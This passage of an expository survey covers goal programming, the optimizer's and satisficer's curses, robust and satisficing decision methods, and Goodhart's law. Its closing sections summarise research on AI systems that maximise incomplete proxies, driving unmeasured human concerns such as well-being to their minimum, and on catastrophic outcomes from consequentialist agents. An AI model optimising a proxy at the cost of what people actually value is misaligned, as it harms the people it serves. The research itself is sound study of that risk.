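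All of these forms set the trade-offs between goals without accounting for which coefficient might be wrong. They are also forms of optimisation. González-Pachón and Romero note that the weighted form is equivalent to maximising a utility function that adds up the separate achievements. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the smallest predicted deviation when estimates are noisy and no plan meets every goal. If profit is the only goal and its target is out of reach, minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising profit.

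Scaling matters because pounds and units of pollution cannot sensibly be added. Between the weighted and lexicographic plans in the table, each acre switched from y to x reduces the profit shortfall by £100 and adds 2 units of excess pollution. Minimising the sum of the raw deviations gives (40, 60). Recording profit in thousands of pounds turns the 100 into 0.1, and the answer becomes (25, 75). Expressing each deviation as a percentage of its target avoids this, but does not work when a target is zero.

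Changing the weights can change the solution just as abruptly. In the farm example, the solution stays at (25, 75) until the weight on profit is 3.2 times the weight on pollution, then jumps to (40, 60). *An investigation of goal programming parameter sensitivity* reports that sensitivity to such choices varies significantly between standard models. Planners can derive weights by asking the decision maker to compare goals in pairs, or vary the weights to see whether the plan changes.

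A strict ranking avoids weights between goals at different levels, but it can make the lower goals irrelevant. If the farmer ranks profit first with a target of £30,000, only (100, 0) reaches it, and the pollution goal has no effect. In 1989 Amador and Romero checked more than twenty published lexicographic models for this problem. All but one had at least one priority level that made no difference, and more than a quarter of the goals were redundant. In the farmer's case, the pollution goal was the only protection against model error.

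Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992) point out in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* that ranking goals can also magnify small errors. Suppose the model predicts a profit of £200 per acre for both crops, the pollution limit is still 150 units, and the farmer ranks an unreachable profit target of £25,000 first. Every plan that uses all the land has the same predicted profit, so the pollution goal determines the choice, and the farmer plants no more than 25 acres of x. If the estimate for x rises by £1, the farmer plants only x, and pollution reaches 300 units, twice the limit.

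### The objection that plans can be inefficient

A plan is *Pareto efficient* if no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Goal programming can produce plans that are not Pareto efficient, and critics have treated this as its most serious weakness.

The plan (80, 0) is an example. By the model's figures, planting the idle 20 acres with y would add £4,000 of profit. The plan is inefficient even for a farmer who also wants low pollution, because (70, 30) causes the same 240 units of pollution and earns £27,000 instead of £24,000. A one-sided penalty gives no credit for exceeding a target, so it does not distinguish a plan that just reaches £24,000 from one that earns more. *The Efficacy of Utility Functions for Multicriteria Hospital Case-Mix Planning* (2023) describes the same problem when a hospital decides how many patients of each type to treat. If the hospital's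 goals are below what it can achieve, the method gives it no incentive to do better.

Setting harder targets does not always fix this. In an example from Ogryczak and Lahoda, a planner wants to minimise two costs, and the efficient combinations run from (1, 2) to (2, 1). With targets of 0 and 3, standard goal programming can return (1, 3), which meets the second target exactly. The first target is out of reach. But (1, 2) has the same first cost and a lower second cost.

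González-Pachón and Romero think critics exaggerated the problem of inefficient solutions, because it has simple remedies. Hannan published a test for whether a solution is efficient in 1980. Masud and Hwang showed that adding one more priority level, which maximises the total amount by which the plan exceeds its targets, makes the solution efficient. Tamiz and Jones developed a more general procedure that finds the goals on which a plan could do better and restores efficiency there.

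The *reference point method* builds efficiency in from the start. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, compares the two approaches. In standard goal programming, no outcome is better than hitting the targets. In the reference point method, a plan that meets every target is still better than one that misses any, but the search for improvement continues after the plan has met them. For goals where more is better, one version minimises the largest value of

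vn − up, where v ≥ u > 0,

and breaks ties by minimising the sum of these values over all the goals. The difference from goal programming is the minus sign, which turns the excess p into a reward.

The solution must be efficient. If another plan were at least as good on every goal and better on one, none of its shortfalls would be larger and none of its excesses smaller, and at least one shortfall would be smaller or one excess larger. Its largest value of vn − up would therefore be no higher, and the sum of these values would be lower, so the method would have returned that plan instead.

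### Whether restoring efficiency restores the exposure to error

These remedies use the same model that may be wrong. With a single profit goal, they leave the farmer as exposed to model error as maximising profit would. Starting from (80, 0), a farmer who keeps the shortfall at zero and maximises the excess ends up planting 100 acres of x.

The farmer may still gain from the change. If crop x really earns £180 per acre, true profit rises from £14,400 to £18,000, because the extra 20 acres make a profit, though less than the model predicted. Leaving them idle would protect the farmer only if planting them lost money, for instance if disease made crop x lose £50 per acre.

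With several goals, the result depends on how the planner restores efficiency. Suppose the farmer wants at least £22,000 of profit and at most 200 units of pollution. The plan (60, 20) meets both goals exactly but leaves 20 acres idle. The table compares it with three efficient plans. One maximises profit within the pollution limit, another maximises the sum of the percentage improvements on the two targets, and the third, the reference point plan, maximises the smaller of those two improvements.

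| Plan | Predicted profit | Pollution | True profit if x earns £180 | True profit if y earns £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 20), inefficient | £22,000 | 200 | £14,800 | £20,000 |
| (50, 50), maximum profit | £25,000 | 200 | £19,000 | £20,000 |
| (20, 80), maximum total improvement | £22,000 | 140 | £19,600 | £14,000 |
| (40.6, 59.4), reference point | £24,063 | 181 | £19,188 | £18,125 |

In this example, each way of restoring efficiency makes the farmer less dependent on the coefficient x and more dependent on y. If the model has overestimated x, all three efficient plans earn over £4,000 more than the inefficient one. If it has overestimated y, one earns the same as the inefficient plan and the other two earn less. The planner cannot tell from the efficiency test whether this change is an improvement.

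Ignizio's *System Stability*, a 1999 article on military planning, offers some evidence that an inefficient plan can be safer. Ignizio compared ten layouts for the radars and launchers of the Patriot air-defence system. An exact search had found the layout with the best ratio of effectiveness to cost. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate designs and favours the better ones, had found another. This layout was inefficient because one of the other eight was both cheaper and more effective.

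Ignizio tested stability by running a genetic algorithm in reverse. It started from a finished design and moved towards worse ones, and he counted the generations until performance fell to a minimum acceptable level. In a separate telecommunications problem, the optimal network's performance fell from 100 to 60 in 10 generations, while a network that started at 94 took more than 20 to fall to 60. Among the air-defence layouts, the inefficient one from the genetic algorithm was by far the most stable. The optimal layout failed after slight changes to combinations of parameters, including equipment positions and estimates of terrain and weather.

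Replacing the stable layout with the one that scored better on paper would have restored efficiency but made the system more fragile. Inefficiency does not explain the stability, because four other layouts were also inefficient by Ignizio's cost and effectiveness scores, and none was as stable. He found the same pattern in all nine problems he studied, but acknowledged that nine could not prove a general rule. His stable designs also came from genetic algorithms rather than goal programming. González-Pachón and Romero otherwise regard efficiency as essential, but they cite his *Illusions of optimality* (1999) when they allow that stability may matter more in fields such as engineering design.

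### Goals with uncertain coefficients

A planner who doubts the coefficients can include that uncertainty in the goals. *Goal programming problems with interval coefficients and target intervals* (1991) replaces single-valued coefficients and targets with ranges. Mulvey, Vanderbei and Zenios (1995), in *Robust Optimization of Large-Scale Systems*, combine goal programming with a list of scenarios and illustrate the approach with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements.

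In their version, the uncertain coefficient is the calcium in navy beans. The usual estimate is 11.4 units per dollar spent, but they consider thirteen equally likely values from 9.5 to 12.5. They minimise the cost of the diet plus a weight times the average squared calcium error, which penalises a surplus as much as a deficit. A weight of zero gives the cheapest diet. A weight of 5 gives a diet that costs 4% more and keeps calcium within 0.02 units of the requirement in every scenario. The cheapest diet misses by more than that in ten of the thirteen. Only the beans make the calcium total vary between scenarios, so a diet with steadier calcium has to use fewer of them.

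Listing scenarios becomes cumbersome when many coefficients are uncertain. Kuchta's *Robust goal programming* (2004) assumes that only a limited number of coefficients in a goal will turn out badly, without specifying which. The planner then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result under that assumption.

For the farm, we ignore pollution and assume that the profit could be as low as £180 on x and £100 on y.

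| Plan | Worst profit if one estimate is wrong | Worst profit if both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| (80, 0) | £14,400 | £14,400 |
| (40, 60) | £18,000 | £13,200 |
| (45.5, 54.5) | £19,091 | £13,636 |

No plan guarantees £24,000. If only one estimate can be wrong, the plan (45.5, 54.5) has the smallest worst-case shortfall. If both can be wrong at once, planting only x, the maximiser's plan, is best. Mixing crops protects the farmer when the errors are unlikely to occur together, but in this example it leaves the farmer worse off when they do.

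Guarding against too many errors can also give a plan that performs poorly under the original estimates. Hanks, Weir and Lunday (2017), in *Robust goal programming using different robustness echelons*, compare several ways of describing the possible errors, including one that allows every coefficient to vary. Mensah and Rocca (2019), in *Light Robust Goal Programming*, consider the earlier methods too cautious and limit how much the total deviation may increase under the original estimates.

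They test this on Kuchta's hypothetical company, which makes three products and has goals for materials, labour, machine time and sales. Each coefficient can vary by 10%. Without uncertainty, the smallest total deviation is 62.5, and they allow it to rise by at most 10%. Their method gives a total of 68.75 regardless of how many coefficients can be wrong, while the totals from earlier methods rise with that number. However, 68.75 is 62.5 plus the permitted 10%, and the method puts the rest of the worst-case miss into separate slack variables, which grow as the planner guards against more errors, so the lower total is weak evidence of better protection.

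*Generalized robust goal programming model* (Lu and Tsai, 2024) allows for errors in both the coefficients and the targets, and can penalise deviations on either side of a target or both. It reports consistently smaller penalties in its experiments than earlier robust models produced. All these methods still need someone to specify which numbers might be wrong and by how much. If growing crop x year after year exhausts the soil, and the farmer's model has no term for soil, a range of £180 to £300 for this year's profit will not account for that.

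## How much overestimation a threshold removes

Estimates that pass a threshold are too high on average, just as the highest estimate on a list is. Marks (2013) named this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse* and compared it with the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The satisficer's curse can arise with a single option, whereas the winner's curse requires rival bidders and the optimizer's curse requires a set of options to rank.

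Suppose an option is truly worth 50 and its estimate is equally likely to be 40 or 60. With a target of 55, the decision maker accepts the option only when the estimate is 60, so every accepted estimate is 10 too high. The low estimates would balance the high ones, but they lead to rejection. With a target of 35, the decision maker always accepts the option, and the errors average zero.

Marks calls this the most general of the three curses. It includes the optimizer's curse because an option ranks first when its estimate exceeds the highest of the other estimates, which acts as the threshold. The idea is older than the name, and Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, credits finance papers of the 1970s with the observation that estimates for adopted projects look over-optimistic because firms don't adopt projects with low estimates.

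### The size of the overestimate

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σv, and each estimate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σe. Options arrive in random order, and the decision maker takes the first whose estimate reaches the target τ. Measuring estimates, true values and the target from the average true value of the class keeps the formulas short. An estimate is a true value plus noise, so its variance is σs² = σv² + σe².

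1. If an estimate is s, then on average a fraction σe²/σs² of it is noise and the remaining σv²/σs² is true value. This is the shrinkage formula again.
2. Among estimates that reach the target, the average is σs·λ(τ/σs), where λ(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)). Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the probability of a value above z.
3. Multiplying the two gives

overestimate = (σe²/σs)·λ(τ/σs)

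expected true value = (σv²/σs)·λ(τ/σs).

For someone who takes the best of n options, only the second step changes, and the expected maximum of n standard normal values replaces λ. Smith and Winkler calculated these figures for equally good options.

The table applies both formulas to projects whose true values average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and whose estimates have noise of 15. σs is therefore 25, so targets of 60, 85 and 110 correspond to z = 0, 1 and 2.

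| Rule | λ or expected maximum | Average number of options examined | Average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to reach 60 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 72.8 | 7.2 |
| Best of three | 0.85 | 3 | 73.5 | 7.6 |
| First to reach 85 | 1.53 | 6.3 | 84.4 | 13.7 |
| Best of ten | 1.54 | 10 | 84.6 | 13.8 |
| First to reach 110 | 2.37 | 44 | 98.0 | 21.4 |

Stopping at the first project whose estimate reaches 85 gives nearly the same overestimate and true value as taking the best of ten. With a target of 110, the overestimate is much larger, about the same as a maximiser would get by taking the best of 70.

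The last two columns rise and fall together because both are proportional to the same number. In this example, every 9 points of overestimate come with 16 points of true value above the class average, regardless of the target or the length of the list. Lowering the target from 110 to 85 reduces the average overestimate by 7.6 points and the average true value by 13.6. So when the noise is equal and thin-tailed (very large errors are rare), lowering the target reduces disappointment only by making the average outcome worse.

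A threshold does reduce search. A satisficer examines about six projects on average to find one that reaches 85, while a maximiser needs to examine ten to do as well, because the maximiser keeps looking even when an early project is excellent. This advantage disappears if all the estimates are already available.

A satisficer who only wants to reach the target might judge projects against the target rather than the estimate. By that standard, a modest target looks better. Projects accepted with a target of 60 are worth 72.8 on average, well above the target. Those accepted at 85 fall just short on average, and those accepted at 110 fall short by 12 points. The harder the target is to reach, the larger the share of apparent successes that are due to noise.

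### When some estimates are noisier than others

The trade-off changes when some options have noisier estimates than others. Suppose a firm is choosing a supplier. Half the candidates have long records, so their estimates have noise of 0.5, and the other half have completed only a short trial, so theirs have noise of 2. True quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the firm takes the first supplier with an estimate of at least 2.

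A supplier with a long record passes 3.7% of the time, while one with a short, noisy trial passes 18.6% of the time. About five in six accepted suppliers therefore had short trials. The true quality of this group averages 0.64, compared with 1.96 for accepted suppliers with long records. The average for all accepted suppliers is 0.86, less than half the target.

Raising the target makes the mix of accepted suppliers worse, because very high estimates come almost entirely from the noisy group. The next table shows the average true quality of accepted suppliers at three targets, first with the noise of 2 and then with even less reliable short trials.

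| Target | Average true quality if short trials have noise of 2 | Average true quality if short trials have noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

In the right-hand column, a firm that sets a higher threshold gets a lower value on average. A firm that picked the highest estimate from ten candidates of each kind would do no better, averaging about 0.56. Taking the first supplier whose estimate reaches 1 gives an average of 0.64 after looking at fewer than four candidates. This advantage of a modest target over maximising the raw estimate comes from model error alone.

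But a maximiser who knows the noise levels can do much better than either. Shrinking the same twenty estimates and taking the highest gives an average above 1.37. The modest target compares well only with a maximiser who trusts a short trial as much as a long record.

### Applying the target to the shrunk estimate

A satisficer can use the same information by comparing the target with the shrunk estimate rather than the raw one. If m is the average true value of the class and T is the true value the decision maker wants, the shrunk estimate reaches T when the raw estimate is at least

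T + (σe²/σv²)(T − m).

The raw estimate must be higher when it is noisier and when T lies further above the class average. Rasmusen derived this rule for a manager who knows what the firm's current policy earns and has to decide whether a new one is better. If the current policy earns 100, new policies average 90, and the spread of true values and the noise are both 15, the new policy's raw estimate must be 110. With noise of 5 the required estimate is 101, and with noise of 40 it is 171.

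Rasmusen offered this as an explanation for why managers seem too cautious. He cites a complaint that companies demanded returns of 30% or more when their actual returns were below 20%. In a survey of finance officers at Fortune 500 firms, 80% thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high, and most of them blamed either deliberate exaggeration or inexperience. Rasmusen's model includes neither, because its forecasts are honest and correct on average. The manager is still right to mark them down.

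The rule also implies that successful firms should be harder to persuade to change policy. If the current policy earned 110 instead of 100, the bar for a new one would rise from 110 to 130, because policies that good are rarer and one that appears that good is more likely to be an error. Managers might find a sensible bar without knowing statistics, by raising it until the policies they adopt turn out better than the ones they replace.

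The higher bar is justified in this example because the current policy is better than an average new one and the manager knows its value exactly. If the manager had only an equally noisy estimate of the current policy, there would be no case for a higher bar, since both estimates would need the same correction. When the class average is above T, the formula lowers the bar. For example, if new policies average 110 and the noise is 15, a policy estimated at 90 has an expected value of 100.

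Suppose the firm requires a shrunk estimate of at least 0.8 from the suppliers with noise of 0.5 and 2. A supplier with a long record then needs a raw estimate of at least 1, and one with a short trial needs at least 4. The firm examines nine candidates on average, as it did with a raw target of 2, but five in six of the suppliers it accepts now have long records. The average true quality of all accepted suppliers rises from 0.86 to 1.24.

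The improvement depends on knowing how noisy each supplier's estimate is. If the firm believes every estimate has noise of 0.5, it sets the bar at 1 for all suppliers, and the average falls to 0.78.

### Requiring confidence that the target is met

A supplier whose shrunk estimate exactly equals the target has an even chance of falling below it. A firm that cares about missing the target can, for instance, accept a supplier only if a lower confidence bound reaches the target. For normal noise, the one-sided 90% lower bound is the estimate minus 1.28 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the target is 1, a supplier with a long record needs an estimate of at least 1.64, and one with a short trial needs at least 3.56.

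| Rule | Share of accepted suppliers with short trials | Average true quality | Average number examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate at least 2 | 83% | 0.86 | 9.0 |
| Shrunk estimate at least 0.8 | 17% | 1.24 | 9.0 |
| 90% lower bound at least 1 | 44% | 1.36 | 15.8 |
| Shrunk estimate at least 1 | 9% | 1.42 | 13.8 |

The lower bound does better than a raw target, and it doesn't require the firm to know what suppliers are usually worth. But shrinking estimates with the right prior gives a higher average quality after less search. The bound would be correct for 90% of all suppliers, but not necessarily for 90% of those that pass. The accepted suppliers with short trials have an average quality of 0.90, below the level the test was supposed to establish. To be 90% sure about a supplier that has passed, the firm has to combine the estimate with a prior.

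### When the decision maker can try again

So far the decision maker has made one choice and kept it. Rasmusen points out that a firm able to reverse its decisions quickly may be right to adopt new policies more readily, because adopting a policy reveals what it is worth. Statisticians study such choices as *multi-armed bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and observes a noisy reward from it.

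In 2017 Paul Reverdy, Vaibhav Srivastava and Naomi Leonard studied bandit problems in which the learner tries to meet a target rather than find the best arm. In one version, an arm is satisfactory if its average reward is above a level M. In another, the learner needs only a stated degree of confidence that the average is above M. They adapted an existing method that gives each arm an optimistic estimate, which is high if the arm has done well or has barely been tried.

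*Correction to “Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems”* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2021) fixes an error in the proofs of their original results. Their bound on how often the learner picks an unsatisfactory arm over T steps grows like log T in the first version. In the second, they originally reported a bound that did not depend on T, but the corrected bound grows like log log T, which they argue is practically constant. For example, with unit noise, an arm half a unit below the target, a permitted error of 5% and the free constant in the proof set to 1, the bound is about 222 picks over 1,000 steps and 245 over a million.

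Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, showed that the cost of learning can stay constant. They measure it by *satisficing regret*, which adds up how far the chosen arm's expected reward falls below the target S at each step:

satisficing regret = Σ max(S − E[μ], 0),

where μ is the true average reward of the arm chosen at that step. Exceeding the target earns no credit. Their simplest method tries every arm once. After that, if any arm's observed average is at least S, the learner picks the arm with the highest one, and otherwise picks an arm at random.

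If the best arm exceeds the target by g, the method's total satisficing regret is at most the sum, over all arms that fall short, of

d + 2/d + 2d/g²,

where d is the arm's shortfall. Take a target of 0.6 and two arms with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. Both d and g are 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 + 10 + 10 = 20.2, whether the learner makes a thousand choices or a million. Picking the bad arm every time would cost 200 over a thousand steps and 200,000 over a million.

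The satisficer's curse corrects itself here. If luck lifts the bad arm's average above 0.6, the learner keeps picking it, and the new rewards pull the average back down until the arm fails the test. A standard maximising method, by contrast, has to keep checking whether a neglected arm might be the best, so the number of times it picks a bad arm grows with log T.

Reverdy and colleagues claimed in 2017 that satisficing regret must also grow with log T. Michel and colleagues respond that the proof relied on a result about finding every arm above the target, when a satisficer needs only one. They give a second method for learners who don't know whether any arm exceeds the target. If one does, the method has constant satisficing regret. Otherwise, its ordinary regret, measured against the best arm, grows with log T, as it does for a standard method.

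The term 2/d is a problem when there are many similar options, because the bound becomes useless as d approaches zero. A shop choosing among all possible prices, for example, will always have some that earn just less than the target. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) avoid this problem in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* with a method called SELECT. It runs an ordinary learning method for a while, takes one of the options that method picked as a candidate and samples it a set number of times. SELECT then keeps using the candidate until the candidate's lower confidence bound drops below the target, and starts again with a longer search.

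SELECT's satisficing regret is also constant when the target is within reach, but the bound depends on g, the margin by which the best arm exceeds the target, rather than on d. Feng and colleagues prove that with K arms, every method has a worst-case regret of at least order K/g. A less ambitious target is therefore easier to learn, since doubling the margin halves this minimum regret. They also found that SELECT performs well on average but can do very badly in individual runs, and they designed a variant in which such runs are much rarer.

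When time is short, a good-enough arm may be the only kind worth looking for. Russo and Van Roy's *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) considers a learner who values early rewards more than late ones. Suppose only about the next hundred choices matter, one arm in five is good enough, and one in a million is the best. The learner has almost no chance of finding the best arm but should soon find a good-enough one.

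Some experiments on satisficing bandits don't test this kind of restraint. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) defines the "optimal" target as the midpoint between the true averages of the best and second-best arms. Only the best arm meets that target, so satisficing amounts to maximising. The target also gives the learner valuable information it didn't have to learn, because setting it requires knowing the true averages of the two best arms.

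These guarantees concern the reward the learner observes, so they do not cover errors that more data will not remove. If a retailer's staff leave some shortages unreported, SELECT can settle on a stock level that meets the target in the records but not in the shop.

*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that the simple method of Michel and colleagues can keep its constant regret when average rewards occasionally change, if one arm stays above the target throughout and the learner has enough time to identify the bad arms before any of them becomes good. Nobody has yet established which of these conditions are necessary.

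## When a higher proxy score means a worse outcome

With equal, thin-tailed noise, a higher target brought more disappointment but also a better average outcome. For the firm choosing among suppliers with very unreliable trials, however, raising the threshold lowered the quality it received. A *turning point* is a proxy level beyond which further increases lower the expected true objective. Where one exists, stopping early can improve both the outcome and the forecast.

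People often discuss such reversals as examples of Goodhart's law, named after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. In the version Marilyn Strathern popularised, a measure stops working well once people make it a target. "Target" here means anything people try to increase, not a level that counts as good enough.

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* variant, choosing the option with the highest proxy score also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary options breaks down at extreme scores. In the *causal* variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the true objective, and in the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the measure. Two kinds of model error especially easily produce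 turning points, past which a higher proxy score means a worse outcome: rare scores that are badly wrong, and features that the proxy omits.

### Rare large errors

Suppose a model scores 99% of options exactly, and their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A recording fault affects the other 1%. Their scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and have no connection with their true values, which also average 0. If the decision maker takes the first option that reaches a target t between 0 and 10, its average true value is

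0.99φ(t) / [0.99(1 − Φ(t)) + 0.001(10 − t)].

The denominator is the share of all options that pass. The numerator is the contribution of the correctly scored options, since the faulty ones contribute zero on average.

| Target | Share of accepted options with faulty scores | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 26% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.02 |

Raising the target from 2 to 3 cuts the share of correctly scored options that pass from 2.3% to 0.13%, but the share of faulty ones that pass falls only from 80% to 70%. The average true value is highest, at 1.79, when the target is about 1.8. The target does not have to be exact, since any target from 1 to 2.3 gives an average true value of at least 1.44.

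A maximiser faces the same problem as the list of options grows. Taking the highest score gives an average true value of about 1.4 from 10 options and 1.6 from 25, but only 1.2 from 100 and almost zero from 1,000. A list of 1,000 contains about ten faulty scores, and the highest of these averages about 9. Past a certain point, searching further therefore makes the choice worse, even if the search takes no time or effort.

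A maximiser who knew about the fault could avoid this by working out the average true value of an option with score s. Between 0 and 10, it is

s × 0.99φ(s) / [0.99φ(s) + 0.001].

An option's corrected value, meaning what it is worth on average given its score, rises to about 2.5 at a score of 2.8 and then falls to 0.47 at a score of 4 and less than 0.01 at a score of 5. Someone maximising the corrected value would therefore choose an option scored at 2.8 over one scored at 5, whereas a maximiser who thinks every score is exact will choose the 5.

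### When errors outnumber good options

A turning point appears when very high scores come from large errors more often than from large true values. Whether this happens depends on the tails of the error and true-value distributions. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution, which has light tails.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus an error. They study how the average goal value of options with proxy scores above a threshold changes as that threshold rises without limit.

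| Case | Average goal among options that pass |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with the goal |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the correlation falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error are independent, there is no Goodhart effect when the goal is heavy-tailed and the error is light-tailed. The benign case occurs when both are light-tailed, and the weak case occurs when only the error is heavy-tailed. When both are heavy-tailed, the result depends on the relative shapes of the tails.

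An example of the benign case is the set of projects whose true values had a standard deviation of 20 and whose estimates had noise of 15. The correlation between estimate and true value is 0.80 across all the projects but 0.41 among those estimated above 110, so the estimates are much less useful for ranking that group. But the average true value of the projects that meet the target keeps rising as the target rises.

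Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the goal. For normal distributions, the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With c = 0, the multiplier of m is the shrinkage weight. They assume that a is larger than b, and this matters. Suppose that weaker job applicants exaggerate more, so that a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The multiplier is then −0.25, and a higher score means a worse applicant on average at every level. Light tails do not prevent this, and there is no turning point because the decline begins immediately.

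In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Doubling an already high threshold cuts the average goal to about a quarter with one version of the error, and to an eighth with a lighter-tailed version. The drop is larger with the lighter tail because an extreme error then requires an even smaller goal. The damage therefore depends on which options have large errors as well as how often such errors occur.

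These definitions describe a limit that a decision maker may never approach. Under them, the recording fault has no Goodhart effect, because only correctly scored options can score above 10. But only about one option in 10²³ scores that high. If the faulty scores had a heavy tail with no upper limit, the example would belong to the weak case, because the average true value would settle at zero instead of falling towards the worst possible value. The name "weak" is misleading here, since the average would still fall from 1.79 to zero.

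### When the proxy omits a feature

A turning point can also occur when every measurement is exact. Suppose a school has ten hours a week to divide between a tested subject (*a* hours) and an untested one (*b* hours), so *a* + *b* ≤ 10. The pupils' true benefit is √*a* + √*b*, but the school measures only the test result, √*a*.

| Hours on tested subject | Proxy | True benefit if the other subject gets the remaining hours | True benefit if the remaining hours go unused |
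|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.45 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Maximising the test result gives a true benefit of 3.16. A school with a target of 2 can meet it with four hours, and its true benefit then ranges from 2, if it leaves the other six hours unused, to 4.45, if it spends them all on the untested subject. It does better than the maximiser only if it spends at least 1.35 of those six hours on the untested subject. The target leaves time for that subject but gives the school no reason to teach it, so the result depends on which acceptable option the school chooses.

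Only the third column has a turning point, at five hours, because each extra hour for the tested subject is taken from the other subject. In the last column, the extra hours would otherwise be wasted, so a higher test result is always better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a general version of this problem. A person cares about several features of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of these features. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level.

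1. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum and some omitted feature is above its minimum.
2. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources.
3. Spending those resources on a feature in the proxy raises it, so it was not at its maximum.

The argument holds only if every feature uses resources that could go elsewhere. If the omitted feature is a by-product of a measured one and uses no resources of its own, lowering it frees no resources and step 2 fails.

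Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks online posts. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so the sum of the four measures the outcome. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and the system raises those two equally while lowering the other two equally. The total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every pair of features they put in the proxy.

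### Whether maximising leaves things worse than before

Driving the omitted features to their minimum is sometimes harmless, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition, *compactness*, under which it is harmful. Compactness requires that, for every level of true utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep pushing a feature to ever more extreme values without exceeding the available resources or letting true utility fall below that level. Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy would eventually push true utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

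Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. In Neth's example, the true objective is happiness plus beauty, x + y, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither below zero. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a gain for someone who starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, because beauty cannot go below zero. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one.

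The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility function with a lower limit. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The rescaled function doesn't meet the condition, but maximising happiness still leads to the same poor state. Whether maximising happiness is a mistake should not depend on how bad things can get in principle.

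Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in any feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot give the best result. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximising the proxy leaves things worse than they are today.

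The school satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best timetable gives five hours to the untested subject. Maximising the test result gives a benefit 1.31 lower than that timetable does. Whether the school satisfies Actual Balance depends on its present timetable. If it now gives one hour to the tested subject and nine to the other, its benefit is 4.00 and maximising makes it worse off. If it teaches each for one hour and wastes the rest, its benefit is 2.00 and maximising makes it better off.

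These conditions describe the harm better than compactness does, but Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. Once every omitted feature is certain to reach its minimum, little is left to prove if we also assume that this would be worse than today. Actual Balance is useful because it gives the decision maker a definite question to ask about each omitted feature. Neth also acknowledges that the results concern the long run and do not show how soon the decline begins.

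### A proxy that helps only a limited optimiser

The harm also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes rather than actions. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and then picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without any information and does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second is an agent that skilfully pursues a randomly chosen goal. It could rearrange the world to suit that goal, with far worse results.

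They prove that an agent can reach an average true value of V, the safety threshold, only if the proxy contains at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

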